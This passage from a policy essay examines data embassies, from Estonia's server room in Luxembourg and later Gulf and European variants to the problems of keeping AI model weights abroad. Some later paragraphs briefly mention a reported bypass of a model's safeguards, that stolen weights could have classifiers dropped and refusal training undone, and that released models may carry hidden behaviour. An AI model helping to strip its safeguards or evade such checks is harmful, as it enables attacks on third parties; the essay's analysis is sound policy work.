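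These rules would apply to the room only if the war reached Luxembourg. A country fighting only Estonia could not lawfully bomb Luxembourg, and an attack there could bring in the rest of NATO. But if NATO were already defending Estonia, Luxembourg would probably be at war too, and its military sites would be open to attack. The room's safety would then depend on distance, air defence and the enemy's respect for the law. The 2017 agreement would add only Luxembourg's duty to take "appropriate measures" to protect the room.

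Real embassies can be bombed too. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called it a mistake and later paid China $28 million for the building. A similar payment would cover the cost of replacing Estonia's servers many times over, but it could not restore a register whose only complete copy had been destroyed.

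### The raid on Mexico's embassy in Quito

The protection of Estonia's data embassy is modelled on that of an ordinary embassy, which a host state can violate. On 5 April 2024, Ecuadorean forces raided the Mexican embassy in Quito and seized Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador. Glas had two convictions for corruption, faced fresh charges and had been living in the embassy since December, according to Reuters' *Mexico tells World Court Ecuador embassy raid was illegal* (2024). The Vienna Convention makes no exception for fugitives, so Ecuador had no right to enter the embassy, though it could have expelled Mexico's diplomats.

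Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice within a week. It asked for emergency measures to protect the embassy and its diplomats' homes, which the court refused on 23 May 2024. The court's president said that Ecuador's promises, made in a letter and at the hearings, covered Mexico's concerns, DW reported. Judge Gómez Robledo, who is Mexican, voted for the refusal because of those assurances, according to a declaration published with the ICJ's *The Court finds that the circumstances do not require the exercise* (2024). Ecuador has also filed a case against Mexico.

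In November 2026, more than two and a half years after the raid, El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026) described Mexico's case as open. A judgment would be binding, but the court cannot enforce it, as Mexico News Daily (2024) noted. Ecuador had Glas in custody from the night of the raid.

Defenders of diplomatic law can fairly reply that such raids are rare and that this one had serious consequences for Ecuador. It drew condemnation from around the world (Van den Berg, 2024, *Mexico takes Ecuador to World Court over embassy raid*). In July 2026 Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, was still demanding redress before the two countries could restore relations (El Litoral, 2026, *México exigió a Ecuador admitir la "invasión" a su embajada en 2024*). Such consequences give other governments good reason not to copy Ecuador.

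Much of what deters a state from raiding an embassy does not apply to a server room. Nearly every government has diplomats abroad to protect, and so has an interest in punishing a raid on an embassy, but very few have a data embassy. Estonia would also find it harder to retaliate, because Luxembourg has no known server room in Tallinn for Estonia to enter in return. And a raid on an embassy makes news because it puts people in danger, while removing some disks from a locked room would not.

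A host also has less reason to break into a server room than an embassy. Ecuador's government wanted to arrest one man and could do so only by entering the embassy. Luxembourg is unlikely to want anything in Estonia's land register as badly, and encrypted disks would be of little use to it. A breach by the host is therefore probably less likely than at an embassy, even though the consequences for the host would be less serious.

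That reassurance doesn't extend to a third state's intelligence service, which might want the population register and would try to avoid detection. Mexico knew about the raid on its embassy the same night, whereas Estonia might never know it had anything to protest about, because its integrity checks would detect changes to the register but not copying.

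## What later arrangements copied and what they changed

In the nine years after Estonia signed with Luxembourg, Monaco became the second state to sign a treaty of the same kind. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia turned the idea into an offer to foreign customers. Britain and Norway have so far agreed only to explore hosting. Ukraine, which had no such treaty, moved its data abroad during an invasion.

| Arrangement | Who may be a guest | What creates the protection | What it covers | Whose law governs the data | How it ends |
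|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco in Luxembourg, 2021 | Monaco only | Treaty | A duplicate of Monaco's government cloud | Luxembourg's, limited by the immunities it promised | Under the treaty's terms; Luxembourg's public account gives no notice period |
| Bahrain, 2018 | Cloud customers from states that Bahrain designates | Host statute | Customers' data in Bahraini data centres | That of the customer's home state | The customer leaves, or Bahrain changes the statute |
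| Saudi Arabia, draft of 2025 | Foreign states, and customers of approved providers | Proposed host statute, plus a treaty or official approval | Data and computing | That of the guest state or the customer's state | Unsettled while the law is a draft |
| Britain and Norway, 2026 | Possibly each other | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Ordinary law | Either can walk away |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Ukraine | Contracts with cloud companies | Copies and running services | The law where the servers are, and that of the company's home state | Under the contracts |

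### Monaco copies the treaty

Monaco covers two square kilometres, so it cannot put a backup site at a safe distance from its main one. In December 2018 it signed a partnership with Luxembourg that included a plan to store sensitive data there with immunity on the Estonian model, according to the Luxembourg government. The hosting agreement followed on 15 July 2021. Its French title, which the Asian Business Law Institute and Singapore Academy of Law reproduce, matches that of Estonia's agreement almost word for word, so the two agreements probably share a template.

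Estonia started with copies of ten chosen databases in Luxembourg, while Luxembourg describes Monaco's copy as a "digital twin" of the principality's sovereign cloud, meaning a duplicate of the whole platform. Having the software already in place should make it easier to restart services from Luxembourg, although the Luxembourg government's account mentions only storage.

Monaco wanted a data embassy to protect against cyberattacks and natural disasters, not invasion. Luxembourg is therefore less likely than with Estonia to have to decide which of two rival governments may collect the servers. Monaco is also outside the EU, so if its agreement sends disputes to arbitration, as Estonia's does, Luxembourg could not object that EU law forbids arbitration between member states.

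Monaco may have gone further than Estonia by creating specific criminal offences for attacks on its data embassy. The reference work by the Asian Business Law Institute and Singapore Academy of Law has a 13-page chapter on "data embassy crimes" in Monaco but none on such crimes in Estonia. Such offences would be useful against burglars and hackers, whom a treaty between two governments does not bind, though Monaco's police would still need Luxembourg's help to arrest anyone there.

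### Bahrain opens the model to customers

To attract cloud companies, Bahrain passed a law for their foreign customers, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, English version, 2018). The decree allows Bahrain to designate a foreign state, whose law and courts then govern data that customers from that state keep in Bahraini data centres. Officials call this a data embassy law. Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law* gives the example of a German company whose data in Bahrain would be subject to German law.

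Bahrain's arrangement protects the customer differently from Estonia's treaty. Luxembourg promised immunity, so its authorities may not search Estonia's room, and no other state's authorities gain a right to search it instead. Bahrain replaces its own authorities with those of another state. In the German example, Bahraini courts would not exercise jurisdiction, but a judge in Munich could order the company to hand over records it keeps in Bahrain, as if they were in Germany.

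The two instruments also differ in who can change them. Luxembourg must give Estonia 24 months' notice to end the treaty. Bahrain enacted its decree alone and could amend or repeal it alone, unless it has promised a particular state otherwise. But host countries can put a statute into effect more quickly than a treaty, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, points out. A single statute can also serve any number of customers, whereas Luxembourg had to negotiate with Estonia and Monaco separately.

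Bahrain has since granted what it calls data sovereignty to a series of states, often during official visits:

- **Switzerland** received it in 2022, according to the World Economic Forum.
- **Italy** received it in January 2025, during a visit by its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority's *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers* (2025).
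- **Malaysia** received it while Bahrain's crown prince was visiting, according to TradeArabia's *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data*.
- **Brunei** received it around the time of talks between its sultan and Bahrain's king, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain grants Brunei data sovereignty, signs six deals*.
- **Bermuda** received it in February 2026, during a visit by its premier, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority's *In line with the Visit of the Prime Minister of Bermuda* (2026).
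- **Cyprus** signed a memorandum of understanding that grants it the same rights, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority's *Bahrain and Cyprus sign data sovereignty initiative to strengthen cooperation*.

Most of these announcements describe grants by Bahrain, and only the Cypriot one describes a document both sides signed. None shows that a government has moved its own registers to Bahrain. The grants cover the data of "subscribers", who may be private companies.

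### Who investigates a theft in Bahrain?

Yeong, the head of the Singapore Academy of Law, finds a gap in this design. If hackers steal a Malaysian company's payroll records from a data centre in Bahrain, the company can sue the data centre for breach of contract, because the parties may choose which law governs their contract. But a theft of personal data normally also leads to an investigation by a regulator or the police, which the parties can't arrange by contract.

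Bahrain has agreed not to apply its own law to the records, and Malaysia's authorities might not step in either. Yeong suggests that the foreign state may not know someone has chosen its law, may never have agreed to enforce that law, or may have no practical way to do so. Malaysian investigators could question the company's managers at home, but they could not seize logs or interview technicians in Bahrain without Bahrain's consent. The theft might therefore not be investigated where it happened.

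Bahrain's public grants answer part of this objection, since a government that accepts data sovereignty during a state visit almost certainly knows about it. But knowing about the arrangement does not give that government investigators who can work in Bahrain. The memorandum with Cyprus could be a basis for investigative cooperation, but its announced subject is the exchange of expertise and the grant itself.

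Yeong also doubts that the decree helps companies whose own governments require them to keep data at home. If Malaysian law required a bank to store its records in Malaysia, Bahrain's willingness to apply Malaysian law would not release the bank from that duty, because only Malaysia could do so. Yeong therefore proposes a "data corridor", in which two states would first align their rules on data protection and security and then sign an agreement on gathering evidence for each other. He thinks the Estonian type may work well for a state that only wants to store data in a second place and occasionally bring them home.

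Investigation is difficult under Estonia's treaty too, but Estonia is the only customer, knows exactly what it has stored, and runs the servers through its own agencies. Bahrain's model has to work for customers that may have nobody in the country.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that combines the two approaches. It defines three kinds of hub:

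- **A private hub** is a dedicated site for one foreign state, under that state's law. Kenya, for example, could use one for its own registers. It would need an agreement between the two governments, as Estonia's room did.
- **An extended hub** lets an outside operator, such as a cloud company, use a site under the guest state's law and sell services there to other customers. It would need an agreement between the governments and another between the operator and the Saudi authorities.
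- **A virtual hub** is a service that a provider based in Saudi Arabia sells to foreign customers, whose data remain subject to the law of a foreign state. The provider would need a minister's approval, but the draft doesn't appear to require a treaty with that state.

A treaty for a private or extended hub could settle who investigates a theft. A virtual hub would have the same gap as Bahrain's model unless the final law closed it, and Yeong leaves open whether it will.

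The public consultation ended on 14 May 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). The World Economic Forum still called the law a draft a year later, and so did Nighat in late August 2026. Neither names a state that has signed up as a guest. ComplexDiscovery listed agreements with guest states among the developments to watch, which suggests there were none in May 2026.

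The law's most important change, reflected in its name, is that the Saudi government wants to sell computing for AI, whereas Estonia wanted a place to keep records. AI computing needs far more electricity and specialised chips than a backup does. A state that can't afford an AI data centre at home might find the offer attractive even if it faces no threat of invasion. But the host is in a region where drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026.

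### What Britain and Norway agreed

On 12 November 2026 the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI signed a statement in Oslo. Cerulus and O'Regan reported that the two countries had announced they might create digital embassies to keep each other's data safe. The official text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more cautiously worded and does not contain the words "digital embassy" or mention immunity. The ministers "committed to explore" several areas of cooperation, including the "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads".

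"Commercial" suggests that companies would run the data centres, whereas Estonia rents its room from the Luxembourg state. "Compute assets" are the machines that run AI and other heavy workloads, so the two governments are considering more than backups. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway's government hopes to follow it with a memorandum of understanding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), but a memorandum is normally not a treaty either.

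If the two countries do host each other's data, each would hold something the other needed, a safeguard Estonia lacks. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that such two-way arrangements may be more credible under stress than dependence on a single host. Both countries are in NATO, but the institute warns that hosts can't assume existing defence guarantees cover another state's data on their territory.

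### Ukraine moved without a treaty

Ukraine had no data embassy when Russia invaded in February 2022. Its parliament had only just changed the law to let the government put its data in the public cloud. Over the following weeks, officials worked with Microsoft, Amazon and other companies to copy registers and move services to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices so that Ukraine could move large databases out of the country without depending on its damaged networks. The Tony Blair Institute credits this migration with helping to keep the state's digital services running.

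The main advantage of Ukraine's approach was that it was faster than Estonia's treaty route, which took years. Ukraine did not have to negotiate with a host government, because the companies already had the buildings, machines and staff.

Ukraine had much less legal protection than Estonia. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) quotes Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that ordinary cloud backups abroad remain "entirely subject to the host nation's courts, laws and warrants". That is slightly too strong, since a foreign state keeps some immunity for its property wherever it is. But Ukraine did not own the servers, and a court can issue a cloud company an order that a state would be entitled to ignore.

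None of this did visible harm in 2022, because the companies and the governments with power over them wanted Ukraine to survive. The companies even provided much of the service free. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that copies abroad are useful in a war and that a state can make them without a treaty. It provides very little evidence about what happens when the supplier or the host wants to stop, which is what a treaty is meant to cover.

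### From backup to AI computing

The Tony Blair Institute sorts such arrangements into four tiers, according to what a state can do with its infrastructure abroad:

1. **Preservation:** The state can recover its data. If Estonia's data centres burn down, its engineers can bring the land register back from Luxembourg.
2. **Technical continuity:** The state can run its essential systems from abroad. The land register operates on servers in Luxembourg, but officials in Tallinn still use it in the normal way.
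3. **Operational continuity:** The state can keep serving people even when its ordinary administration can't function. A refugee in Finland can prove who she is and what she owns while a foreign army holds Tallinn.
4. **Capability:** The state can use cloud services, computing power or AI abroad that it could not build or run on the same scale at home.

The second and third tiers are easy to confuse because the same servers might support both, but the third also needs a lawful authority to make decisions and a way for displaced people to log in. The institute recommends that governments decide in advance who may order the switch and under what conditions, since the responsible minister may be hard to reach when it is needed.

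The institute considers only the first tier "relatively well-established", and even this rests on a few cases, chiefly Estonia and Monaco. Ukraine is the best evidence for the second and third tiers, but it reached them through companies rather than a digital embassy. Estonia's 2026 plan to run its services from abroad during an occupation is meant to reach the third. The Saudi hubs mainly concern the fourth tier, which the British and Norwegian plans might also reach.

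Nieto's standard is stricter than the institute's. He describes a "true data embassy" as an active duplicate that automatically takes over public services in a crisis. Estonia's room has mainly held copies, so the original data embassy might not qualify. The institute's scale is more useful here because it counts a backup as a real achievement and still shows how much remains to be done.

The fourth tier also involves suppliers. A host can promise not to seize servers, but the institute warns that the host's guarantees may not cover embargoes, the allocation of computing power or a company's decision to cut off access. Estonia needs little from its suppliers once its backup equipment works, but for AI a state may need a company's model, its chips and its continued permission to use them.

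To address these risks, the World Economic Forum's paper proposes terms for governments to negotiate, grouped under political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. Several go beyond what Estonia obtained from Luxembourg. A joint commission could review every request for access to the data, and both sides could rehearse moving the workloads to another provider. The paper also suggests time-limited protection against surges in the host's own demand. This would matter little for a backup but more for a running AI model, because a host short of AI chips would be tempted to serve its own hospitals and companies first.

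No state has to follow these recommendations. Gartner predicts that at least 15 per cent of nations in unstable regions will have formal data embassy agreements by 2029, but the Tony Blair Institute, which favours the idea, concedes that demand is uncertain and the economics unproven.

### The charge of sovereignty washing

Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, argued in August 2026 that data embassies risk becoming "sovereignty washing". The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting a dependent arrangement as independent. On this view, a government can sign an agreement, open a facility and declare its data sovereign while foreign companies still control the underlying technology.

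Saudi Arabia is Nighat's clearest example. Its plans rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, so a guest state would still depend on American companies in practice. Nighat sees the same weakness in Estonia's original data embassy, which also relied on private technology companies. Nighat also doubts that poorer countries can copy Estonia quickly, because Estonia had spent decades building digital government and had a stable host and EU law behind its agreement.

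The objection is strong for the Saudi hubs and weaker for Estonia, because a company that sells a server can't switch it off as a cloud company can close an account. Nighat writes that an embassy fails if the treaty, the host's stability or the companies' goodwill fails. Losing a supplier's goodwill could be disastrous within hours for a live service on a foreign cloud, but for an encrypted backup on Estonian-owned machines it would be a nuisance for some time before it became a disaster. EU law also offers less support than Nighat suggests, because it does not specifically protect the room.

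The Tony Blair Institute had made the opposing case three months earlier. It argued that most states can't build all the infrastructure they need, so they will have to depend on others and should choose those dependencies carefully and limit the damage if one fails. Joseph Jarnecki, of the London think tank RUSI, made a similar point to Cerulus and O'Regan, rejecting the idea that a country is stronger with everything inside its own territory.

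Both sides have some interest in the outcome of this debate, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. The institute has received very large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder. The World Economic Forum paper's contributors include people from Amazon Web Services, Palantir and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that markets its own digital embassies. Nighat's employer sells no cloud services, but a critic of large technology companies also has a position to defend.

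Nighat and the institute are partly answering different questions. Nighat asks whether a data embassy makes a state independent, which it usually doesn't, while the institute asks whether a state is better off with one, which for a backup it usually is. If a missile destroys the only domestic data centre that holds a country's land register, a copy on American-made servers in Luxembourg is far better than none. The comparison is harder for a country that could spend the same money on a second site at home, especially one large enough to put that site out of danger.

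Nighat worries most that data embassies will work just well enough for governments to stop asking who controls the chips and the cloud, a question that a successful backup doesn't answer. Estonia, at least, has kept asking, and is building its own platform and looking for other trusted countries to work with. A government that bought a ready-made hub from Saudi Arabia would have less reason to build up similar expertise, and might discover what it depended on only when the supplier withdrew.

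## How model weights differ from state registers

On 12 June 2026 the United States, without notice, sent the American company Anthropic an export control directive covering its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

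Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

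On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored both models the next day. The department and the company had negotiated privately for eighteen days, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to a letter quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

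Luxembourg must give Estonia two years' notice before ending the data embassy. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, had no notice of the US government's decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US export control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

The episode was a mild test of dependence, though, because the two models had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but few ministries can have come to rely on a model in three days. A national copy would have helped only if Anthropic had delivered it in that time. A tax office that had used one model for two years and then lost it for months would be in greater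 danger, but it could carry on if it had a copy on its own servers.

Estonia and Luxembourg wrote their agreement for state registers. How much of its protection would apply to model weights depends first on who owns the weights.

### Ownership

A developer normally owns the weights of a commercial model and lets customers use them under certain conditions. If Estonia bought a licence to keep a copy in its data embassy in Luxembourg, the developer would normally still own the weights, and Estonia would have to follow those conditions.

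The copy of the weights would probably count as part of Estonia's archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. The agreement treats all data that Estonia stores in the room as its archives. The agreement's definition of equipment and licences covers only assets that Estonia owns, but its definition of data does not require ownership. The developer's lawyers could argue that borrowed weights are not "Estonian data", a term the agreement uses elsewhere. Their argument would be stronger if the developer's own engineers had installed and run the copy, because the archives clause covers only what Estonia itself stores.

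The copy is unlikely to count as one of the protected "licences". These licences must be assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data, and Article 5 adds that the data centre must need them to operate. Luxembourg's government also described them to the Chambre des Députés as belonging to Estonia. Unlike a database program, a language model does not fit this description, because it stores no registers and the data centre works without it.

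If a developer ended Estonia's licence for a model and Estonia kept using it, the developer could ask a Luxembourg court to order Estonia to stop. Bailiffs could not seize the disks, but the data embassy agreement might not prevent the court from hearing the case. Ordinary state immunity might not prevent it either, because a licence is a commercial contract. The 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity also makes an exception for disputes over intellectual property infringed in the court's own country. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled, so the developer would probably also rely on its contract and on trade secrets law.

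The treaty would therefore still largely protect model weights from seizure, but it would protect them less from court orders than it protects a register. Estonia would also have to comply with a contract, and Luxembourg's commitments could not extend an expired licence.

### Permission to send the weights abroad

Estonia can copy its land register to Luxembourg without a foreign government's permission, but an American developer may need the US government's permission to send model weights there. The US rules on exporting weights have changed twice in two years.

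In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models to any country, and officials would have refused applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which would take ten thousand chips about 116 days at full speed if each did 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the rule excluded smaller closed models and all open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An exception favoured companies from eighteen allies and partners, which did not include Estonia or Luxembourg.

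The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule also deletes the export category created for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so American export rules no longer have a general licence requirement written for weights.

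But the June directive did not depend on that category. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One is a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials tell a particular company by letter that it needs a licence, because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

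The Commerce Department had never before treated remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software in the cloud was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's powers. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), House members asked whether the department had followed the statute's procedure for public notice.

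These objections would do little to help a state that wants the weights themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, so the developer has probably not "released" any technology to that person. Giving someone the weights probably is a release, so the US government would have a firmer legal basis for blocking delivery of a national copy than it had for cutting off the service.

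Estonia is in a stronger position once the copy is in Luxembourg. Washington can forbid Anthropic to send updates or help with repairs, but it can't send anyone into the data centre to take the weights back. However, American export rules can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. The June directive covered re-export as well as export, and a similar condition on a national copy could require Estonia to get an American licence before moving it from Luxembourg to a second host. The 2017 agreement doesn't address these American controls, because Luxembourg can waive only its own powers.

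### A register can be read, but a model has to run

An official can look up who owns a farm in the land register on an ordinary computer. Model weights contain no such entries to look up, so a computer has to run a very large calculation with them to produce an answer.

Storing the weights is the easy part. Their size is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the number of bytes each one takes up. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Engineers can round the numbers to save space, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote about running this model on a laptop.

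The largest open models are much bigger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

| Bytes per parameter | Qwen 3.8 27B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 1 | 27 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 0.5 | 13.5 GB | 500 GB |

Any of these would fit on a few ordinary disks, but a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. A common type of AI server has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. Qwen fits on a single chip, with room left for the text it is working on. Kimi K2 needs one such server at half a byte per parameter, two at one byte, and four at two bytes. Anthropic has not published the size of Fable 5, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many servers it needs.

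A model's speed depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. A model like Qwen uses nearly all its weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, so with 54 GB of weights it can produce at most about 62 tokens a second for one user. It can serve many users in the same pass, but each conversation takes up more memory. A ministry with thousands of staff would therefore need far more computing power than one person with a laptop.

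All this makes the guest state more dependent on its host. An eight-chip AI server can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as twenty average households, and the agreement does not require Luxembourg to supply a set amount of power. Estonia and Luxembourg's IT authorities must also agree on the equipment, so Luxembourg could refuse AI servers without breaching the agreement. If it accepted them, the ban on entering the room would protect them like anything else inside. Their separate immunity from legal process is less certain, because the agreement defines equipment as assets used for storage, and AI chips are used mainly for calculation.

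Estonia would also have to buy the chips, and most suitable ones are subject to American export rules. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned companies. It also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, which include Bahrain and Saudi Arabia but not Luxembourg. For export controls, a room in Luxembourg is therefore safer than a hub in the Gulf, though the United States may change its lists again.

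### What confidential computing adds

Weights that Estonia only stores can stay encrypted, like any backup, but a server must decrypt them to run the model. A live register must also decrypt data to use it, but a well-designed database can do this one record at a time. A running model needs all its weights in memory, so anyone who could copy that memory would have the complete model.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware that protects data while the server is processing them. In a typical arrangement, the guest state would start the model as follows:

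1. Estonia stores the encrypted weights in Luxembourg and keeps the key on a computer in another country.
2. When the server in Luxembourg starts, its processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip, and sends it to the computer that holds the key.
4. That computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the approved software. If both are correct, it sends the key.
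5. The server decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The hardware encrypts this memory or blocks access to it, so a technician who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read them.

An intruder who replaced the approved software with a program that copied the weights would change the fingerprint, and the key would never arrive.

Physical access is probably the most serious of the protection's known weaknesses here. In 2025 academic researchers built cheap devices that fit between a processor and its memory, and used them to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD hardware. The manufacturers generally do not promise that the protection will withstand an attacker who can open the machine. Other researchers have inferred secrets from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. The fingerprint only identifies which software is running, so it does not reveal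 flaws in the approved software. The guest state also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, usually an American company, and may need its certificates to check the signature.

None of this keeps the model available if Luxembourg cuts the power. It also adds a new way to lose the model, because a restarted server could not decrypt the weights if it could not reach the computer that holds the key.

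Encryption is therefore a weaker fallback for a running model than for a stored register, so the treaty's ban on entry matters more. Attacks with cheap devices require physical access to the machine, and Luxembourg has promised to keep its officials out. The hardware makes it harder for a lone technician to break that promise unnoticed, but a host government with a laboratory and plenty of time might still get past it.

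### A stored model falls behind

Registers and models both go out of date. Estonia can update the stored copy of a register on its own with the next transfer from Tallinn, but each time it wants to replace a stored model with a better one, it needs the developer's agreement and perhaps an American licence.

The developer may release several better models while lawyers are still working on the agreement. If the agreement took as long as the 2017 one, a model that Estonia chose at the start would be two and a half years old when it reached the data embassy.

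An old model can still be useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company retested the flaws from the Amazon report, all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the tasks were simple, but many of a ministry's tasks are simple too. Estonia could also make up for a model's outdated knowledge by having the software supply the current text of a law with each question, since the room already has a copy of the State Gazette.

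The safeguards also become outdated, and Estonia could do less about that. After the Amazon report, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. A national copy without access to such updates would remain vulnerable to techniques discovered after its delivery.

Luxembourg's legal promises still hold as model weights age, but the weights lose value unless the supplier keeps cooperating. A supplier state that wanted to put pressure on Estonia could refuse to provide the next version and wait for the current one to become outdated, without having to break into the data embassy.

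### Who a leak would hurt

If someone stole Estonia's population register, the main victims would be Estonia and the people in it. A theft of commercial model weights would also hurt the developer, which could lose much of the value of a model it had spent heavily to train. The theft could also hurt people with no connection to either country if criminals or a hostile army used the model to attack hospitals or power grids.

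Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public because it has strong safeguards, and limits Mythos 5, which has fewer, to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Some of Fable 5's safeguards are separate classifiers, which someone who stole the weights could leave out. Others come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can often undo that. A stolen copy of Fable 5 might therefore be close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

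A developer would also find it hard to supervise a national copy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse and investigate new ways around its safeguards. The Luxembourg agreement forbids the host to censor or inspect the room's communications, and a government would probably not want to send a foreign company a record of its officials' questions. Without such records, the developer could not tell whether someone in the ministry was using the model to break into foreign networks. Anthropic or the US government could reasonably refuse to deliver the weights on those terms.

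Model weights would also tempt the host more than registers do. Luxembourg has little use for Estonia's land register, but it could use a powerful AI model for the same purposes as Estonia. During the June suspension, Luxembourg's officials and companies lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. During a longer suspension, a host holding another state's working copy would have a reason to break in that it has never had with a register.

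Legal protection against theft by a third state is as uncertain for weights as it is for registers. The agreement's standard for guarding the room is the one Luxembourg applies to its own state data. That standard might be adequate for a population register, but it looks too low to protect weights of this kind from the intelligence services that Lutnick worried about.

### Models a state trained itself or took from an open release

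Most of these difficulties arise because somebody else owns the model and has a reason to keep the weights secret, so they would shrink or disappear if the state trained the model itself. The weights would then be Estonian data on any reading of the 2017 agreement, there would be no licence to expire, and Estonia could make a new version whenever it had the money and the chips. Public institutions can train models on a modest scale. In 2025 two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter.

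Even a state's own model could become subject to American export controls. King & Spalding noted that the January 2025 rule would also have covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. That rule is no longer in force, and a small country's model would have been well below its threshold, but a later administration could try the same approach.

An open release gives the state less control than training its own model, but far more than a commercial licence. Many open releases have permissive terms that the developer can't withdraw later, but some have conditions, so Estonia's lawyers would still need to read them. American export rules have an exception for widely disseminated software, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, and the January 2025 rule did not restrict open weights. Theft is not much of a concern, since the thief could download the same file.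 Estonia does need to know that nobody has altered its copy, and the fingerprint checks it already uses for its registers can establish that. They can't show whether the developer hid unwanted behaviour in the model before releasing it.

The Luxembourg arrangement fits these models best, but a state needs it less for the weights themselves. Qwen's 54 GB would fit on a memory stick, and Estonia could send a copy to every embassy by diplomatic bag, as it did with its registers twenty years ago. An inviolable room would be more useful for protecting the servers that run the model, any version officials had trained further on confidential files, and the questions they asked it.

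## Three ways to keep a national copy of model weights abroad

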